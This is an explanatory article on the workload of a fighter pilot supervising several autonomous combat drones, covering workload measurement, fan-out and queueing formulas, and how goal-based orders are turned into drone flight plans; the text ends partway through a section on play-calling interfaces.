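# Workload and command by intent when one person directs several autonomous aircraft

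## One pilot and several autonomous aircraft: the task and the terms

Crewed-uncrewed teaming means flying uncrewed aircraft alongside crewed ones, with a person in a crewed aircraft directing them. Air forces now plan to have one fighter pilot direct several jet-powered drones, with software on each drone doing the flying and much of the tactical work. The drones act as wingmen, aircraft that support a lead aircraft. They can carry sensors, jammers or weapons into places where a commander would rather not send a person, and they cost less than fighters. Delivery companies have a related arrangement, in which one remote pilot on the ground oversees many small drones. Both arrangements are limited by how much one person can attend to. Psychologists use the term "workload" for the share of a person's limited attention and effort that a task demands, while military officers more often say "cognitive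 load".

The US Air Force's programme for such drones is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 from General Atomics and the FQ-44 from Anduril, and planned to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. By September the goal had become 500 by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, expects the first to enter service around the end of the decade. He expects F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. Proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per crewed fighter, and the Air Force has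 given no clear official number. One of its generals, Luke Cropsey, has warned that the data could overwhelm pilots. The Air Force plans to choose the main supplier of the software that will carry out the pilot's orders by summer 2027.

The proposed ratios come from different sources. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) explains that the figure of 1,000 aircraft came from assuming two drones for each of about 500 advanced fighters. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, called the number "somewhat arbitrary", according to Janes. Janes also reported him saying in September 2024 that planning had started from three to five drones per crewed aircraft and was moving higher. Lockheed Martin's chief executive said in January 2025 that an F-35 could already control eight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can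 Do Things 'We Didn't Think Were Possible'*. The same article reports that Joseph Kunkel, an Air Force general, found the workable ratios "bigger than we thought" and called the exact number classified. A pilot may be able to direct fewer aircraft well in a fight than the cockpit can send commands to. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles one person can direct at an acceptable level of performance.

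### What the pilot has to do

Directing drones adds to the work a fighter pilot already does. Task & Purpose's *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots*, drawing on the historian Peter Aleshire, describes a pilot alone in an F-16 who reads some 20 items of information off the head-up display, has about sixteen choices on the switches of the control stick, and listens to a radio full of other people's calls. The pilot also has to fly the jet, stay in formation and keep track of a fight that may stretch over hundreds of miles.

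Software flies the drones. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the programme, described two layers of this software at a February 2026 panel, published as the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and safe, while mission autonomy supplies the tactics that a pilot on board would otherwise provide. The fighter pilot uses a tablet to send commands over a datalink to the mission autonomy, and receives information about whether the drone is carrying them out. This is supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors machines that handle their own moment-to-moment control.

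The supervising pilot still assigns tasks, monitors their progress, settles exceptions (events that the autonomy cannot resolve and that need a human decision) and decides about weapons. A 2022 demonstration gives some idea of how these duties combine. At a trade show, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace let a reporter from Task & Purpose try a mock cockpit with six simulated drones. The mission was to destroy a surface-to-air missile and jam the enemy's equipment. When the drone assigned to the jamming lost its sensor, Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot who works for the company, told it to loiter and gave its job to another. Then the weapons on a bomb-carrying drone failed, enemy fire brought down two more drones, including the replacement jammer, and a cyberattack disabled the crewed fighter's weapons. Hurst then judged the mission no longer viable.

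A company wrote that scenario to show off its displays, and nobody measured the workload, so we can't use it to estimate how many drones a pilot can handle. It does show that responding to failures is harder than giving the first assignments. Each time something failed, someone had to notice it, work out which remaining aircraft had the right equipment, and give a new order, and the failures came close together.

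The Air Force does not want to hand decisions about weapons to the drones. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Kunkel as saying that fully autonomous drones would not fit "the American way of war". The pilot may therefore have to judge a target from another aircraft's sensor picture. A pilot who takes over a drone from someone else in mid-mission also has to find out what its last controller told it to do. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that experiments with the drones, told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that dozens of people might deal with a single CCA in a day.

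### Workload, overload and underload

Task load is the amount of work that a system requires. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen, in *Situation Awareness, Workload and Performance*, treat workload as the demand that this work places on a particular person's finite capacity. Two pilots can perform the same task equally well while one has plenty of spare capacity and the other has hardly any. If the task load rises, both at first maintain their performance by using their spare capacity, but the pilot with less of it starts to slip sooner. When neither has any left, both perform badly no matter how hard they try, which is called overload.

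A pilot who handles three drones without a mistake may be far from their limit or right next to it. The main reason for measuring workload is that an observer cannot tell which from performance alone.

Underload, the opposite problem, occurs when a person has too little to do for too long, so their attention drifts and they react slowly when something happens. It is a greater risk for someone supervising reliable machines on a quiet day than for a pilot in combat, although a long flight to the combat area could also cause it.

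Low workload can also result from ignorance, because people work as hard as they think they need to. Harris and colleagues describe simulated air combat in which pilots with a poor grasp of the tactical situation had both low workload and low performance, because they did not know that they should have been working harder. In a drone test, a pilot who reports an easy mission may have had excellent software, or may have failed to notice that two of the drones were in trouble.

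### Situation awareness

That is why careful studies measure situation awareness alongside workload. Mica Endsley's standard definition, which Harris and colleagues adopt, has three levels, each building on the one before: perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A pilot might see that a drone has turned back (perception), realise that it is low on fuel (comprehension) and foresee that the northern side of the search area will soon have no sensor over it (projection).

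There is a lot for the pilot to know. Harris and colleagues give a list, checked with test pilots and weapons instructors, of what a fighter pilot should be aware of in combat beyond visual range. Ten entries cover friendly aircraft, including their position, limitations, current task and the effects of their weapons. If a drone counts as a friendly aircraft, four drones add forty items. The pilot probably does not need them all. In simulated engagements between flights of crewed fighters, the first improvements in a team's awareness raised performance most, and later ones raised it less.

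The usual test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes the simulator, blanks the screens and asks questions such as where a given aircraft is or what it will do next, then compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. The freezes interrupt the task, and the questions can alert pilots to things they had not been watching. Mansikka and colleagues moved the questions to the debriefing, where an instructor replays the mission, stops at important decisions and scores each item of the pilot's knowledge as right or wrong. This avoids interrupting the flight, but pilots have to remember what they knew at the time.

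### How researchers measure workload

Most of the experiments on this subject rely on asking people. The commonest questionnaire is NASA-TLX, the NASA Task Load Index, on which a person rates a task just completed on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, success, effort and frustration. In the full version the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. If *r* is the rating on a scale and *n* the number of pairs it won, then

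overall workload = (*n*₁*r*₁ + *n*₂*r*₂ + … + *n*₆*r*₆) / 15

Harris and colleagues point out an odd consequence of the formula. Each scale appears in five pairs, so no scale can have a weight above 5/15, or one third. Someone who answers consistently leaves one scale with no wins, and that scale's rating drops out of the score, however high it was. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the six ratings, which is sound only if the six sources matter about equally. A more serious weakness for work with several drones is that people fill in the form afterwards, from memory, and their answers may reflect the mission's average workload or its worst moment. Three exceptions within twenty seconds could overwhelm a pilot whose workload was comfortable on average.

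Simpler ratings, such as the ten-point Bedford scale, are quick enough to use during a flight, but they give only one number and little clue to what caused the workload.

Another approach is to add a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, and measure how well the person does it. Slower responses suggest that the main task has used up the person's spare capacity. But the second task also takes attention away from the main one, as does a long questionnaire if a pilot has to answer it while flying.

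Physiological measures don't require the pilot to answer questions. The heart tends to beat slightly faster and more regularly under mental load, and a chest belt can record it in real time. But heartbeats differ a great deal between people, so each pilot needs a resting baseline, and only fairly large differences in workload show up. Measuring heart-rate variability also takes at least three minutes of recording, which is too long to isolate a brief peak in workload. Pupils widen and blinking changes as workload rises, but the equipment is difficult to set up and calibrate in a simulator, and Harris and colleagues consider eye measures almost impossible to use in real flight. None of these methods is good enough to use alone, and a result deserves more trust when a rating, a performance score and a test of awareness agree.

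### Four levels of command

The workload of supervising a drone depends heavily on the kind of order the drone can accept. Suppose a pilot with four drones wants to find a missile launcher somewhere in a square of countryside. The pilot could direct the search in four ways.

| Level of command | The order | What the human decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Heading, height and speed, aircraft by aircraft | Every turn that each drone makes | How to hold the ordered heading, height and speed |
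| Waypoints | A list of points for each drone to fly through | Each route, and how the routes fit together | How to fly from one point to the next |
| Tasks | "Search the north-east quarter", and so on for each drone | Which drone does what, and who replaces whom | The route and search pattern inside each quarter |
| Goal with limits | "Find the launcher within 20 minutes, stay south of the river, do not fire" | The goal, the limits, and any exception | Which drone searches where, how, and what changes if one drops out |

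If covering each quarter takes ten waypoints, the pilot enters forty waypoints at the second level, gives four orders at the third and one at the fourth. Steering is continuous, so it can't be counted this way.

The difference grows when something goes wrong, such as one drone's sensor failing halfway through the search. A pilot who is steering must notice the gap and fly another drone into it by hand, while the remaining two also need attention. With waypoints, the pilot has to draw a new route for at least one aircraft. With tasks, the pilot picks a replacement and tells it to search the failed drone's quarter, much as Hurst did in the mock cockpit. With a goal, the software redivides the ground among the three working drones and reports the change. The pilot needs to act only if those three cannot finish in time.

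The last of these is command by intent, in which the pilot states a goal and its limits, and software decides which aircraft act and how. The pilot gives fewer orders, but stating a goal well takes more thought than specifying a waypoint. Because the pilot does not choose which aircraft goes where, it may also be harder to understand why a drone has turned north, or to notice that the software has misinterpreted the order.

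The Air Force has placed its programme at the upper end of this scale. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, a set of U.S. Air Force briefing slides, contrasts "direct aircraft control" of the service's older remotely piloted aircraft with "intent-based commands and monitoring" for CCAs. Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that the first pilots to try the interface initially wanted to see everything and control every detail of what the drone did. After watching it perform hundreds of times in simulation, and especially when they had demanding work of their own, they asked to see less and began to give orders resembling plays. A play is a prepared team behaviour, such as searching an area, that the operator calls by name and can adjust. It falls between a task and a goal, since the pilot chooses the method and the software fills in the details.

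### The cockpit and the desk

Hurst compares the fighter pilot's new role to that of an air battle manager, an officer who directs other aircraft from a console without also flying one. Operators at a desk can give the vehicles nearly all their attention, spread the information over large screens and, if the team is large enough, pass some vehicles to a colleague when things get busy. Fighter pilots have to read a small tablet while the fight continues, often with their hands occupied. They also make hard turns and may have to evade a missile just when a drone needs a decision.

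Flying and fighting therefore leave a pilot with less spare capacity than an operator at a desk, and how much is left changes from minute to minute. If the operator can direct eight vehicles, a pilot with the same software and mission can probably direct fewer. A desk study can still show which kind of order makes less work, or how workload changes as vehicles are added, but the maximum number of vehicles it finds is much weaker evidence of how many a fighter pilot could direct.

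## Theory: why workload grows with the number of aircraft

One pilot can't steer four drones by hand, because steering one leaves no time for the others. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) use driving as an example. A driver has to steer almost the whole time the car is moving and can look away only for a moment, so nobody can drive two cars at once. A drone in level flight can be left alone for longer than a car in traffic, but it needs its pilot again when it has to turn, descend or avoid something. While the pilot steers it, the other three keep flying under old commands.

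Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured how fast a robot's performance declines when its operator turns to something else. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, turning away for set periods to deal with a second robot and do mental arithmetic. With a joystick, they had to attend almost constantly just to keep the robot at about 30% of its best possible progress, even though it avoided obstacles by itself. A robot given a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, by which time the joystick-steered robots were making little or no progress.

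Steering by radio also requires a fast, unbroken link. Crandall and colleagues list delay and intermittent communications among the difficulties of remote driving. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, compare a delayed link to inattention, since both leave the robot on its own until the next command arrives. A jet drone flying at 250 metres per second covers half a kilometre during a two-second delay, so the pilot would be correcting a position it had already left. If an enemy jams the link, the pilot can't steer at all, even with attention to spare.

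The drone therefore needs enough software to continue without help. *GURU* (2026) describes trials by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, sometimes without communications or GPS. It also notes that US civil rules require a waiver for one person to fly more than one small drone at a time, which is a legal limit rather than a universal technical one.

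### Deriving fan-out from two times

If a drone can carry on alone for a while, the pilot can use that time for the others. Interaction time (IT) is how long the pilot must spend on one drone before leaving it alone again. Neglect time (NT) is how long the drone then performs acceptably without attention.

Take invented values of 20 seconds for IT and 100 seconds for NT. The pilot spends 20 seconds on the first drone and then has 100 seconds before it needs attention again. Five other drones fit into that gap at 20 seconds each, and the pilot gets back to the first one just in time. Fan-out is therefore the number of other drones that fit into the gap, NT/IT, plus the drone the pilot started with. This is the form that Crandall and colleagues give:

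FO = NT/IT + 1

With the invented values it comes to six. Olsen and Goodrich had reached the same result earlier by way of attention. One full cycle lasts IT + NT, and the pilot is busy with this drone for IT of it, so the drone takes a share IT/(IT + NT) of the pilot's time. Here that is 20/120, or one sixth. Six such shares use up all the time there is, so fan-out is one divided by the share:

FO = (IT + NT)/IT

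Olsen and Wood's own measure looks slightly different:

FO = AT/IT

Activity time, AT, is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command. It differs from neglect time because a robot may be moving while its operator is still watching it. If O is the fraction of the interaction time during which the robot is also active, then AT = O × IT + NT, and dividing by IT gives FO = O + NT/IT. FO is six, as before, for a drone that keeps working while the pilot attends to it (O = 1), and five for a drone that circles without making progress until the pilot has finished giving the new order (O = 0).

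Olsen and Wood turned to activity time because their measurements of neglect time were too long. They had first measured neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. But people in the experiment didn't wait for that. They redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it shorter errands because they didn't trust it. Neglect time thus depends on the operator as well as the machine, and a pilot who keeps checking a drone that is doing fine in effect shortens its neglect time.

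They then tested the equation in races with cash prizes, in which eight people at a time searched simulated mazes for ten targets with up to 18 robots. The simplest robots stopped at the first obstacle, a better kind bounced off and tried again, and the best planned a path around the obstacles they could sense. In a cluttered maze, people kept an average of 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, 2.9 of the better kind and 5.1 of the best. With fewer obstacles, the averages were 1.8, 3.4 and 9.1.

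Nobody can time an operator's thoughts directly, so Olsen and Wood calculated interaction time as activity time divided by fan-out (AT/FO). All three kinds of robot had the same controls, so if the equation was right, their interaction times should have been the same. In these two races they were, within statistical error. A smaller screen, on which people had to scroll, increased the calculated interaction time for every robot. The increase was largest for the simplest kind, which the equation doesn't predict. People using those robots could barely keep one going and spent their time entering commands instead of planning. The equation is therefore a fair approximation, but a poor one when fan-out is near one.

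Fan-out also depends on speed. It fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times faster, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. A jet that meets new threats every minute will have a shorter neglect time than a slow drone with identical software on an empty route. When little goes wrong, the formula allows a large fan-out. A neglect time of an hour and an interaction time of one minute give a fan-out of 61, so the fact that one trained operator can supervise dozens of delivery drones does not by itself contradict the formula.

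### Choosing a drone and picking up the thread

The formula treats interaction time as fixed, however many drones there are. Olsen and Wood divide this time into four parts: looking over all the robots and choosing one, recalling what it was doing and what its problem is, working out what it should do next, and entering the command. Entering the command is a minor part of the work when there are many robots. The first two parts probably grow with the number of robots, because a longer list takes longer to look over and more varied situations leave more to recall at each switch.

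Olsen and Goodrich think this recall probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. Recall is harder with mixed fleets, because a pilot who switches from a drone with a jammer to one with bombs has to remember what the second drone can do, as well as where it is and what it was told to do. Switching also takes time, and Crandall and colleagues point out that the neglected robot's performance may keep declining during it.

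Software can choose the next drone for the pilot. This saves the pilot from searching for it, but the pilot may take longer to recall the drone's situation without knowing why the software chose it. The software can also choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a system that ranks robots by lack of progress and keeps presenting a robot with a broken wheel, even though the operator would do better to abandon that robot.

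A small increase in interaction time can reduce the number of aircraft one person can direct. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each additional drone adds two seconds to every interaction. With five drones, an interaction takes 28 seconds, so attending to the other four takes 112 seconds, which is more than the 100 available. With four drones, an interaction takes 26 seconds and attending to the other three takes 78, so the limit drops from six drones to four.

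The evidence for this growth is indirect. In the speed test, Olsen and Wood's calculated interaction time for the bouncing robots fell by more than a quarter as fan-out fell. We would expect this if people with fewer active robots spent less time choosing and switching between them.

### When several drones need the pilot at once

Six drones fit into the first example only because they take turns perfectly, each one needing attention at the moment the pilot finishes with the last. Real drones will not queue up so neatly. Suppose instead that the same times are averages, that the actual times vary at random (following an exponential distribution), and that the pilot serves drones in the order in which they call. Standard queueing theory then gives the chance that no drone needs the pilot, for *N* drones and *r* = IT/NT:

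*P*₀ = 1 / [1 + *N**r* + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*² + … + *N*! *r*ᴺ]

The pilot is busy for a share 1 − *P*₀ of the time, and a drone that calls waits on average *N* × IT/(1 − *P*₀) − IT − NT before the pilot turns to it. With the invented 20 and 100 seconds:

| Drones | Share of time the pilot is busy | Average wait for attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 60% | 13 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 28 seconds |
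| 8 | 93% | 52 seconds |

Doubling the drones from four to eight quadruples the average wait. At six, the number the simple formula allows, a drone waits longer for the pilot, on average, than the pilot then spends on it. Some waits will be much longer. In combat, the calls would also bunch together more than this model assumes, because one missile battery or burst of jamming can affect several drones at once.

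The same difficulty arises with other kinds of robot. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten laboratory robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages give no upper limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. For driverless cars, *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) sets the number of supervisors by how often one must be free when a car needs help, for example 99% or 99.99% of the time. It finds a benefit in letting supervisors share the work, which a pilot alone in a fighter cannot do. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) has the robots decide whether to join the queue for help or continue without it and risk a failure. This shortens the queue, but the software then judges that risk instead of the human.

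A drone may also wait because the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The waiting time WT is the sum of waits in the queue and waits caused by lost situation awareness. In the running example, 20 seconds of waiting would reduce fan-out from six to 3.5, or three aircraft in practice.

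To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most with some military or piloting experience, each supervise four simulated aircraft on a strike mission. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one half-hour session with seven such changes and another with 13. The display came in four versions, ranging from a plain table of times to one in which the computer armed and fired unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. In the other three versions, the operator gave the commands to arm and fire.

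Problems that operators failed to notice accounted for 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. An operator would forget to fire and leave an aircraft circling over its target, or let one fly into a threat area without redirecting it. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits measured in the harder session into the formula, predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the display. The drop was smallest for the most automated display, but even there unnoticed problems reduced predicted capacity considerably.

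One of the displays, which highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to spread out the work, did harm because its users became absorbed in perfecting the schedule while aircraft that needed them waited. With only three people for each version, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the result suggests that an aid meant to reduce workload can itself take up attention.

The revised formula adds unnoticed waiting to interaction time, as if the pilot had spent those seconds working, although Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only when the pilot was doing nothing else. The formula now estimates how many aircraft will perform acceptably rather than how much of the pilot's time they take. A pilot can be past that limit and feel quite relaxed, as in the simulated air combat where Harris and colleagues found low workload and low performance together. The waits come from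 a test with four aircraft and would probably be longer with eight, so the formula is likely to overestimate how well a pilot can manage larger groups. Cummings and Mitchell offer it only as an upper limit.

### Keeping the aircraft apart

So far each drone has been a separate job, but drones sharing airspace can also get in each other's way. Among *N* drones, *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs could come into conflict, which is 6 pairs for four drones and 28 for eight. Doubling the number of drones more than quadruples the number of pairs. Counting the fighter as well, the figures are 10 and 36.

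A pilot who had to check every pair of drones for conflicts would soon have no time for anything else. In practice, most pairs are too far from each other to matter, and software on the drones can keep the others apart, so the pilot handles only the conflicts that the software can't settle. But a pilot who draws the routes personally also has to foresee where they cross, which is much harder with eight routes than with four.

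None of the fan-out formulas includes a term for interactions between pairs of aircraft. Crandall and colleagues explicitly assume that the robots are independent, meaning that no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. Neither condition holds for wingmen in the same flight.

Dependence between robots can also improve performance. In a later experiment in the same paper, 24 people each managed three robots that collected targets in a maze, and any robot could collect any target. Predictions based on measurements of individual robots were close in simple mazes, but in complex mazes with the less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They had stationed the robots in different areas and ignored any robot whose area had no target. A pilot whose drones can substitute for one another can likewise ignore one, if the mission can spare it.

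### An attention budget for a fighter pilot

Fan-out assumes that the operator has no other task, but a fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. Suppose that flying and fighting leave 40% of the pilot's attention free (an invented figure). With an interaction time of 20 seconds and a neglect time of 100 seconds, each drone needs attention for 20 of every 120 seconds, or about 17% of the time. The pilot can therefore direct two drones, which take 33%, but not a third, which would raise the total to 50%. A desk operator with no other task could direct six of the same drones.

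Now suppose the pilot commands the drones as a group, and that composing the group's orders and following its progress takes 20% of the pilot's attention however many drones there are. Suppose also that handling each drone's exceptions takes another 4%. The total for *N* drones is then 20% + 4% × *N*. Five drones take 40%, so the pilot can direct at most five.

With a group order, the pilot no longer has to command each aircraft separately, but still has to handle each one's exceptions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) states that the effort of operating a robot swarm grows in proportion to the number of robots when each needs its own command, and more slowly when several share one. Exceptions still add work with every aircraft. Even if the group order took no attention at all, exceptions at 4% per drone would limit this pilot to ten drones.

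A group order also has a fixed overhead, so it takes less of the pilot's attention than direct orders only when there are two or more drones. For a single drone, it takes 24% of the pilot's attention, against 17% for direct orders.

The result is sensitive to these figures. If the fight intensifies and the fighter takes more of the pilot's attention, leaving only 28% free, the number of drones the pilot can manage under a group order drops from five to two. It also drops to two if exceptions double to 8% per drone while the free share stays at 40%. If both happen together, the pilot can manage only one drone. This is likely, since an enemy who attacks the fighter will probably attack the drones as well. A pilot who could comfortably manage five drones at takeoff could therefore have far too many ten minutes later, even if the drones and their software have not changed.

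The budget is also generous, because it fills every second of the pilot's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Applied strictly, that limit would leave this pilot 10% for drones, which isn't enough for even one. The limit may be too strict here, since flying a familiar aircraft is partly routine and may not count in full, but a fully occupied pilot has no spare time when two exceptions coincide. If each exception takes 20 seconds, 4% means that each drone raises one about every 500 seconds. With five drones, the chance that a second exception arrives while the pilot is handling the first is about 15%, assuming exceptions arrive at random.

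### Why one maximum number misleads

Neglect time ends when performance drops below an acceptable level, which somebody has to choose. Crandall and colleagues show that a stricter standard shortens neglect times and so reduces the number of robots one operator can handle. A commander who will accept a search that misses a tenth of the ground can give a pilot more drones than one who won't. The number also depends on which drones are in the team. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues replace the single formula with a test of whether each robot can wait while the operator serves all the others. Suppose three drones each need 20 seconds of attention, and two can run alone for five minutes but the third for only 30 seconds. Together they take up about half of the operator's time on average, but the team fails the test because serving the first two takes 40 seconds, which is longer than the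 third can wait.

Estimates of how many aircraft one person can direct depend heavily on what is measured, as a recent experiment shows. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality display for supervising drones that inspect buildings, and used Olsen and Wood's equation to decide how many drones to test. From preliminary trials and the planned rate of events, they estimated an activity time of 263 seconds and an interaction time of 24.8 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. Six experienced drone pilots then supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones for seven minutes each.

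The pilots' average workload rating, on a scale from one to ten, was 4.2 with five drones, 5.8 with ten and 6.3 with 15. Their score for knowing the state of the drones fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten, and barely changed with 15. By that measure, they were already losing track below the predicted limit of 10.6. They still inspected more points with each larger fleet, about 198, 382 and then 482, but there were only 532 points to inspect, so the largest fleet was also running out of work. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and regard five to ten drones as the practical range. They expect delays and faults in real flight to lower the bound. The 70% rule would have given a limit of seven.

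Later papers nevertheless repeat round numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits Olsen and Wood with finding that the benefit of extra robots levels off at about eight, but adds that the point depends on the task and that some tasks have no such point. Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper explains the levelling-off with a sketch. The averages they measured ranged from 0.9 to 9.1 as they changed the robots, the obstacles and the speed, with the same controls in most tests.

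The number of drones alone doesn't determine workload, even for one person doing one task. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones, asked them which colour of drone had vanished, and had them rate their workload after each clip. People tended to rate the same number of drones as more work when the group had just shrunk slightly than when its size hadn't changed, and as the same or less work when it had just grown slightly. The effect was modest and disappeared when the size changed a lot, and the task involved only watching. But if the effect carries over to the cockpit, a pilot who has just lost one drone out of five may find the remaining four harder to manage than a pilot who set out with four.

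## How an order for a goal becomes the actions of several aircraft

Suppose a fighter pilot with four drones gives the order "watch this sector, stay outside that missile's range, report before engaging". Another pilot would have a fair idea of what to do, but software has to turn the order into headings, heights and sensor settings for each aircraft. The order doesn't specify how often the drones must look at each part of the sector. The software can't identify "that missile" until someone marks its launcher on the map. "Report before engaging" might mean that a drone must wait for permission to fire, or only that it must send a message first.

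### What an order has to contain

In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction a person can give a machine: a goal to reach, a plan to follow, things to avoid, things to include, and priorities for choosing between outcomes. A machine given a goal may use any means available, while one given a plan must follow it whatever the result. The machine must report when it can't reach a goal, follow a plan, or avoid or include what it was told to.

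The example order has a goal, a limit and a rule about reporting. With some invented details to fill the gaps, it might look like this:

| Part of the order | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, with a test of success | See every part of the sector at least once every 15 minutes until 14:00 | The software can't tell whether three drones would be enough, or when to stop |
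| Priority | The road matters more than the woods | If drones run short, the road may go unwatched |
| Limit | Stay outside the launcher's range, even if the launcher moves | The drones may keep clear of a place that the launcher has left |
| Permitted risk | Risk one drone to identify a launcher, but none to identify a truck | The software may lose an aircraft over something trivial |
| When to ask | Wait for permission before firing | A message sent one second before firing would satisfy the wording |
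| Lost link | Continue for ten minutes, then fly home | The pilot can't predict what a drone will do once it is out of contact |

A pilot can't dictate all this during a fight, so most of it has to be in the software before takeoff. *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (Dudek, 2025), a thesis on commanding drones from a fighter cockpit, describes a system Dudek built for this in the simulator of the Bundeswehr University in Munich. Its pilots can set rules, for example about what a drone does when it has no task. These rules have no time limit and apply whatever the current task is. Dudek compares them to rules of engagement, which lower commanders may not change.

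Priorities are harder to write down. Miller suggests expressing them as scores. For instance, each minute without a view of the road might add five penalty points, and each minute without a view of the woods one. The software adds up the points for each option and picks the one with the lowest total, so if only one drone remained, it would watch the road. Miller's worked example is a system that shares out radio capacity on a battlefield. The difficulty for a pilot is that somebody has to choose the numbers before the flight, when nobody knows which trade-offs will come up.

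### From the order to the flight paths

The pilot marks the sector and the launcher on a map and chooses a type of task, here reconnaissance. In Dudek's system, these choices start to fill in a form with four parts: the type of task, the object or area it concerns, the condition for success, and settings such as the search pattern. If the pilot leaves the last two blank, the software uses standard values or calculates suitable ones from the situation.

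The software next works out which aircraft to use. Suppose one drone would need 40 minutes to sweep the whole sector, and the order allows 15. Two drones would take 20 minutes, which is too long. Three would take just over 13 minutes, and four would take ten. The software could send three and keep one in reserve, or send all four and have more time to spare. The order doesn't settle which is better, so the software follows a default that the pilot may not know about.

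The software also has to check whether the goal and the limit are compatible. If the launcher's range covers one corner of the sector, the drones must look into that corner from outside that range. Suppose their sensors reach 20 kilometres and the corner extends 30 kilometres into the missile's range. The drones can't observe the last 10 kilometres, so no plan can satisfy the whole order. Under Miller's rule, the software has to report this to the pilot, who can shrink the sector or accept more risk. If the software dropped the corner or the limit without telling the pilot, the pilot would misunderstand what the drones were doing.

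Each drone's share of the sector is then divided into smaller jobs: fly to the starting point, sweep a strip, turn, and sweep the next one. A route planner draws paths that stay outside the missile's range and checks that each drone has enough fuel to fly them. To keep the aircraft apart, it can give each drone its own strip of ground and, where strips meet, its own height.

Dudek lets the pilot choose whether to review changes to the mission plan before the drones act on them. For a review, the software makes the changes on a copy of the plan, which the pilot then activates or discards. Without a review, the drones change course at once. A review can catch an accidental input or a misunderstanding, but the pilot then spends longer on each order.

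Once the plan is active, software on each drone works through that drone's tasks in order and gives commands to its autopilot, sensors and weapons. Dudek's drones do nothing towards a later task until they finish the current one. This is somewhat less efficient, but it makes their behaviour easier to follow.

The pilot now needs reports, but not too many. Dudek and Schulte's *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* describes which reports would be useful at each stage. Before a task, the drone's software can describe what it intends to do. During the task, it can show the current action and the reason for it, and alert the pilot when its forecast of success changes. Afterwards, the most important report is whether the task succeeded, and an account of the fuel and weapons used may also help.

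Suppose the enemy then shoots down one of the four drones. The other three can still cover the sector in just over 13 minutes, so the software redivides the ground and informs the pilot. If a second drone goes down, a sweep takes 20 minutes and the remaining two can no longer meet the order. The pilot then has to decide whether to accept longer gaps, give up part of the sector or call for help. Because the order specifies 15 minutes, the software can handle the first loss alone and recognise the second as an exception.

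### Calling a play

Writing an order with this much detail takes time. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes a shortcut borrowed from American football. A quarterback is fully occupied during the game but can still direct ten other players by calling a play by name, because they have all learned what the name means.

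The software equivalent of that learning is a task model, a branching diagram of everything the team can do. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack always includes flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, which the drones can do in three ways, one of which is to use a decoy. The pilot and the planning software share the diagram, so when the pilot calls "ground attack", the software can use it to determine which parts are compulsory, which it may choose, and that it still needs a target.

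The pilot can fill in as much of the diagram as time allows, but nobody would want to fill in all of it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a plan that specifies a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16, which would be out of date long before takeoff.

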